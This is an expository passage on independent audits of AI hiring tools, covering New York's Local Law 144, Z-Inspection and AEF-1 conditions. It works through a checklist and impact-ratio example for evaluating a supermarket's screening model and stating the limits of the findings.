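One of the auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* compared Local Law 144 to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. The comparison has some merit, since Gerchick and colleagues could count the faults in 116 audits only because the law had made employers publish them. The Comptroller's staff found their 17 potential violations in audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already tracked down. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) draws lessons from the same kind of audits for other cities and states, on matters such as data requirements and the choice of metrics. Their firm, Eticas.ai, has turned the work into compliance software, so it gains if more places pass such laws.

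The law may also have changed some companies' habits. One auditor said that clients now had a single document describing their AI system, and that the audits had introduced new ways of thinking. But the auditor was describing their own clients, and we have no comparable account from those clients.

Some later laws avoid particular weaknesses of New York's. Illinois makes developers responsible for having an audit, though only for catastrophic risks, and California will have a register of auditors. It is unclear whether legislators learned from New York's experience. Neither measure creates a public archive of the audits themselves, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend because some employers and auditors replaced their 2023 report with the 2024 one at the same web address.

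A weak law can also encourage bad habits, and many employers have now spent several years explaining why the law does not apply to them. Early news reports told the public that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, which the law has never required.

Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot determine whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, which is the most important question about the law. Another city could avoid this problem at little cost by requiring every large employer to file a short statement each year saying whether it uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion, how much weight the tool's output carries, and why the law does or does not apply. Researchers would then know how many audits to expect, and inspectors would have a written claim to check.

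## Checks before an evaluation begins, and what to do when one fails

Some of the faults in New York's audits were visible before anyone calculated a ratio. If most applicants in the records have not stated their race or sex, the auditor already knows that the comparison will be unreliable, and can turn down the job or promise the client less. Several organisations have written procedures that help with this decision, though none wrote them specifically for hiring software.

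### How Z-Inspection begins

In 2019, Roberto Zicari and colleagues at Goethe University Frankfurt began developing Z-Inspection, a process for assessing the ethical risks of an AI system. Its three phases are set-up, assess and resolve. During set-up, the team checks some preconditions, recruits its members and decides what the assessment will cover.

An early version had an unusually clear rule for when to stop. Frankfurt Big Data Lab's *Z-inspection* lists three checks:

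1. The inspectors have no conflict of interest with the organisation they will examine.
2. They have no conflict of interest with the vendors of the tools they will use.
3. The team has assessed its own potential bias.

If all three checks pass, the inspection goes ahead. If only the check on tool vendors fails, it still goes ahead, but the inspectors restrict their use of specific tools. If the team has a conflict with the inspected organisation or fails the check on its own bias, the inspection stops.

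It makes sense to treat conflicts with tool vendors more leniently. An inspector who owns shares in the hiring software firm has a reason to overlook problems anywhere in the evaluation, but one who works for the maker of a fairness-testing program can avoid the conflict by using a different program. The lab's team included people from Intel and IBM, so a ban on all such ties might have excluded some members.

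The check on the team's bias is the hardest to apply. The lab did not explain how to measure bias in a team, and since everyone who works on AI has opinions about it, applying the check strictly would stop every inspection. A practical alternative might be to have each member write down what they expect to find, and to add people with other expectations if the answers are all alike.

In later slides about the process, Zicari gives a longer list of questions for the set-up phase. The team asks who requested the inspection and why, who has an interest in it, whether it is mandatory, whether the results will be public and how people will use them. It also asks which stakeholders it has left out and why, and whether it will repeat the inspection later with different participants.

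Suppose the hiring-software firm requests an inspection because a large client is threatening to leave, and plans to give its sales staff a summary and keep the rest private. The inspection could still be honest, but the inspectors would know from the start that the firm was likely to quote only the favorable parts, and they could insist on publishing the whole report.

The later list also includes the question of how the participants will address conflicts of interest, which seems to allow a team to manage a conflict instead of stopping. This is more flexible than the early rule but easier to abuse, because a team that wants the work can nearly always think of some safeguard.

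A Z-Inspection team has a leader, a rapporteur who keeps the record, ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and specialists in the field where the system is used. Zicari recommends more than one specialist, with different points of view. The team also includes a representative of the system's users, and medical teams may include patient representatives. The users of a hiring model are recruiters, so a team that followed this list literally could include a recruiter but no job applicants.

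The team then decides how much of the system's surroundings to examine. Zicari counts this among the most important ethical and political decisions in an assessment. For example, a team that excluded the supermarket's online application form would not discover that the form timed out before blind applicants could finish.

### An inspection of a lung-scoring system

From April to December 2021, a Z-Inspection team assessed a neural network that scored how badly COVID-19 had affected different regions of a patient's lungs. Z-Inspection teams collect the claims made about a system and look for evidence behind each one. They treat a claim without evidence as an assumption and therefore a possible risk, which they call an "issue". The experts describe each issue in their own words, then agree on which of the EU's principles for trustworthy AI it concerns.

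Zicari's example of an issue doesn't name the system, but it closely fits this one. The experts found it hard to link the input image to the severity score because the system had so many complex parts. They recorded this as a problem of transparency, human oversight and technical robustness. A doctor who can't tell how an image led to a score will struggle to notice when the score is wrong.

The same method would work for a hiring model. If the vendor claims that recruiters can explain every rejection, the team could pick 20 rejected applicants at random and ask the recruiters why each was rejected. If the recruiters could not give any reasons, the team would have found an ethical problem that does not depend on the impact ratio.

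It is less clear how independent these inspections are. *How to Assess Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Zicari, Amann and colleagues, 2022) calls the healthcare cases "independent assessments", but members of the initiative have also described them as self-assessments that they conducted with the systems' owners. The owners did not pay the members. Zicari acknowledges that the process depends on the owners cooperating in good faith, so it would not suit a vendor with something to hide. The initiative has also helped design a system that explains how a neural network classifies skin lesions, and anyone who took part would have a conflict of interest if they later inspected it.

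The lung case shows that the method can uncover an ethical issue, but it does not test the set-up phase. Testing that phase would require comparing inspections that began with these questions to inspections that did not.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, released AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard that mainly concerns outside evaluations of AI developers' models. Transluce's event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers at the launch from Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio and other research organisations.

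As Adan and colleagues summarise AEF-1, it has four main requirements:

- **Access:** the evaluator can at least send open-ended queries, and ideally can also examine the model's internals.
- **Resources:** the evaluator has enough time for a thorough assessment and enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests.
- **Freedom of analysis:** the evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.
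- **Disclosure:** the evaluator is open about the methods.

SecureBio, which helped to write the standard and tests whether models could assist with biological attacks, has published an account of how it meets these conditions. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will use, and another without safety filters. It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. Developers can read its reports before publication and point out confidential information, but they cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers whether any redactions affected its conclusions.

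If SecureBio thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. A failed condition therefore does not necessarily stop the work, whereas a conflict of interest would under Z-Inspection's early rule. Disclosure is reasonable when readers can work out how the missing access affects the result. It is less useful when the evaluator had so little access that the result means almost nothing.

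Adan and colleagues object that the organisations that drafted standards such as AEF-1 mostly already had the resources to meet them. Eight of the African projects they studied with the PAAI framework were evaluations with an African evaluator. None of the eight documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions, and Adan and colleagues think few academic evaluations anywhere would. The two projects that came closest fell short because of funding, not because a technology company restricted them.

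Some of these conditions are also stricter than necessary for questions about bias. An evaluator who treated AEF-1 as a minimum requirement would have had to turn down the Dutch childcare benefits case, where tables of past decisions served as evidence without anyone querying the system.

Neither objection justifies accepting weaker evidence from evaluators with less money. A sample of 50 women is too small to show whether the gap in the hiring example is real, whoever collects it. A fairer solution is to require only the evidence each claim needs and to help these evaluators pay for it.

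### Settling the question before the data arrive

The government institutes that had run the joint tests with Kenya released their first guidance for third-party evaluators on 24 July 2026, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). In the guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to decide why they are doing an evaluation, define exactly what they will measure, and state what they are leaving out.

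The Network also considers preregistration best practice. Evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and even draft the results report, before starting work on the model. For the hiring model, a draft might say "The model passed ___ of the ___ women who applied" and specify whether incomplete applications count. The auditor who raised the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.84 by dropping incomplete applications would then have had to choose that method before learning how it changed the ratio.

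Another piece of advice is to adjust a test on one set of data and report the results from another. This would also help an evaluator who is searching for disadvantaged groups. As calculated earlier, comparing 20 groups at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If the evaluator searches one half of the applicants and counts a disparity only when it reappears in the other half, a false alarm has to happen twice in the same group, and the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.05²)²⁰, or about 5%. However, each half contains fewer people, so the margins of error are about 40% wider.

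The guidance covers automated tests of language models, mostly of what a model can do, and assumes that evaluators use existing tests. It doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, and a bias audit measures something close to that tendency. A bias auditor can still follow its advice on practices such as recording the model's version and settings, trying the test on a small subset first, and reporting the uncertainty.

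France's institute published separate advice for evaluators with limited resources. According to the summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), these evaluators should first establish what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. If the supermarket intends to keep the model whatever the evaluator finds, a report for the supermarket alone is probably a waste of effort. A public report might still be worthwhile, because applicants or a regulator could act on it.

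### Reporting formats

These checks help readers only if the report includes the answers. A standard form is one way to ensure that it does. An audit card, for example, summarizes the context of an audit in a structured format, such as who the auditors were and what access they had.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a broader format that covers an evaluation from its design to its publication. They drew on 52 papers about evaluation practice and built a website that fills in much of each card automatically, because busy evaluators have rarely taken up forms that they must complete by hand. Applied to about 100,000 published results for language models, the format showed how much was missing:

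- At least one basic setting that a reader would need to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure.
- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

These were mostly tests of ability, so the figures may not apply to bias audits. Automatic cards also cannot include unpublished information. Reuel and colleagues leave it to preregistration to cover commitments that evaluators make before a test, such as the choice of method.

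*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a report template and tools for the earlier stages of an evaluation, including a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life and a set of interview questions for each of those people. These two tools are useful at the start because the vendor may have trained a hiring model while the supermarket set the cut-off score. An evaluator who interviewed only the vendor would not learn why the supermarket chose that score.

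Kim and colleagues tried their framework on a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They found that it worked in both organisations and identified problems specific to each system. However, they were testing their own framework, and they describe the evidence as early. The Network's members have not settled how flexible report templates should be, given how much evaluations vary, as UK AISI noted in February 2026.

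### Six checks for the hiring model

Suppose the supermarket asks a university team whether its screening model treats women and men unequally. They agree to compare selection rates and to count an impact ratio below 0.80 as a disparity worth acting on. The team then works through the table below, which combines the procedures above with the evidence in earlier sections. No organisation has adopted or tested the table in this form.

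| Condition | What to ask for | What counts as met | What the team may still conclude if it is not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model's decision on every application, its version and the cut-off score | A check shows that these decisions came from the version in use | **Narrower claim:** the rates in the decisions supplied, with a warning that nobody confirmed their source |
| Data | All applications from a stated period, applicants' own statements of their sex, and a separate count of applications | The counts match, and both groups are large enough for the question | **Narrower claim:** a range that allows for the missing people. **Decline** if the range is too wide to be useful |
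| Openness | A contract covering scope, time, follow-up requests, redaction and publication | The team can pursue surprises and publish an unfavourable result | **Narrower claim** if time is short. **Decline** if the company can block or rewrite the findings |
| Independence | A list of fees, shares, past work and hopes of future work, and who chose the team | No tie gives the team a reason to prefer one result | **Narrower claim:** a calculation that others can repeat, with the tie disclosed. **Decline** if a member has a stake in the vendor and will not step aside |
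| Competence | Who on the team knows statistics, recruitment, the law, ethics and applicants' experience | Someone qualified covers each part of the question | **Narrower claim:** only the parts that the team can judge, such as the ratio but not its legality |
| Accountability | A plan for working papers, re-checks, complaints and corrections | A second team could repeat the work from the original records | **Narrower claim:** a provisional result that nobody else can check. **Decline** if the client also forbids corrections |

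If every condition is met, the team proceeds with the original question. Otherwise, it can proceed with a narrower claim or decline the evaluation and explain why.

The choice depends largely on whether readers could detect the problem and allow for it. If the report states that the sex of 40 applicants is unknown, readers can take that into account. When a vendor deletes a finding, readers can't allow for it because they don't know it existed. A vendor's veto over publication is therefore a reason to decline, even when the team has excellent data.

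Strength in one condition can sometimes make up for weakness in another. If the supermarket pays the team but anyone can repeat the calculation from a published table, readers have less need to trust the team. But even a fully independent team could not compare women with men if the records did not show who was a woman.

The team may want the fee or the publicity, which would give it a reason to decide that every condition is met. It could reduce this risk by asking an outsider to review the completed table and by publishing the table with the report. Readers would then see what the team had accepted without checking. The AI Assurance Levels serve the same purpose in audits of frontier AI companies.

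A condition can also fail after work has started. The team might begin with 100 applications and check that each has a decision, a date and a stated sex before it asks the supermarket for the rest. If the team later finds that the log omits unreadable CVs, it should go back to the row on data and either narrow its claim or stop.

### What to say when declining

Suppose that the vendor will release the model's decisions only if it can approve the report. The team asks for a right to correct factual errors instead, and the vendor refuses. The team could then publish a short statement:

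> The team declined to evaluate this model because the vendor required the right to block the findings. The team did not examine the model and has no finding on whether it treats women and men unequally.

The second sentence is there because readers might take the refusal as proof of bias, when the vendor may simply be cautious. The team should settle its right to publish such a statement before it signs any confidentiality agreement.

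If the team declines the vendor's terms, it could still run a paired-application test without the vendor's permission, though it would be answering a narrower question.

The team may also decline an evaluation because of the model's purpose. For example, it would not need to calculate pass rates before rejecting a model meant to screen out likely trade union members.

### A conclusion with its limits stated

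Now suppose the supermarket accepts the team's terms and supplies records of 2,040 applications. The model passed 300 of the 1,000 men, 210 of the 1,000 women, and 10 of the 40 applicants who did not state their sex.

The team can calculate how much those 40 people could matter. The ratio would be lowest if the ten who passed were all men and the 30 who failed were all women:

(210 ÷ 1,030) ÷ (310 ÷ 1,010) = 0.66

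It would be highest if the ten were women and the 30 were men:

(220 ÷ 1,010) ÷ (300 ÷ 1,030) = 0.75

The missing information therefore cannot lift the ratio to 0.80. The other checks turn up two more gaps. The supermarket has no reliable record of which applicants could do the job, and nobody on the team is an employment lawyer. The team proceeds with a narrower claim:

> Version 4.2 of the screening model, at the cut-off score the supermarket used, passed 30% of men and 21% of women who applied for shop-floor jobs through the supermarket's website between 1 January and 30 June 2026. The impact ratio was 0.70, below the agreed threshold of 0.80. These figures exclude 40 applicants who did not state their sex. Including them would put the ratio between 0.66 and 0.75, whatever their sex. The team did not examine ethnicity, age or disability, people who abandoned the application form, or recruiters'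 decisions after the screening. It could not compare error rates, because there is no reliable record of who was qualified. It offers no opinion on whether the disparity is lawful. The supermarket paid a fixed fee in advance and could correct errors of fact, but could not change or block the findings.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, recommends that evaluators state the contexts to which their results apply. In this example, the report could not serve as evidence about another employer's applicants or about version 4.3 of the vendor's model. A headline saying the model "is biased against women" would also overstate the findings, because the team knows the outcomes were unequal but not whether the model made more mistakes about women.

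A favourable result needs the same limits. If the ratio had been 0.97, the vendor would probably have wanted to advertise the model as "independently certified as fair", although the team had examined only one disparity at one employer over six months. The contract could require the vendor to print the exclusions wherever it quotes the result.

A conclusion about ethical risk can take the same form, but it has to separate the team's counts from its judgements. The team might report that none of the 1,520 rejected applicants received a reason or a way to appeal. It could then say that it considers this unacceptable for decisions about people's livelihoods, and state who took part in that judgement and whether any of them disagreed.
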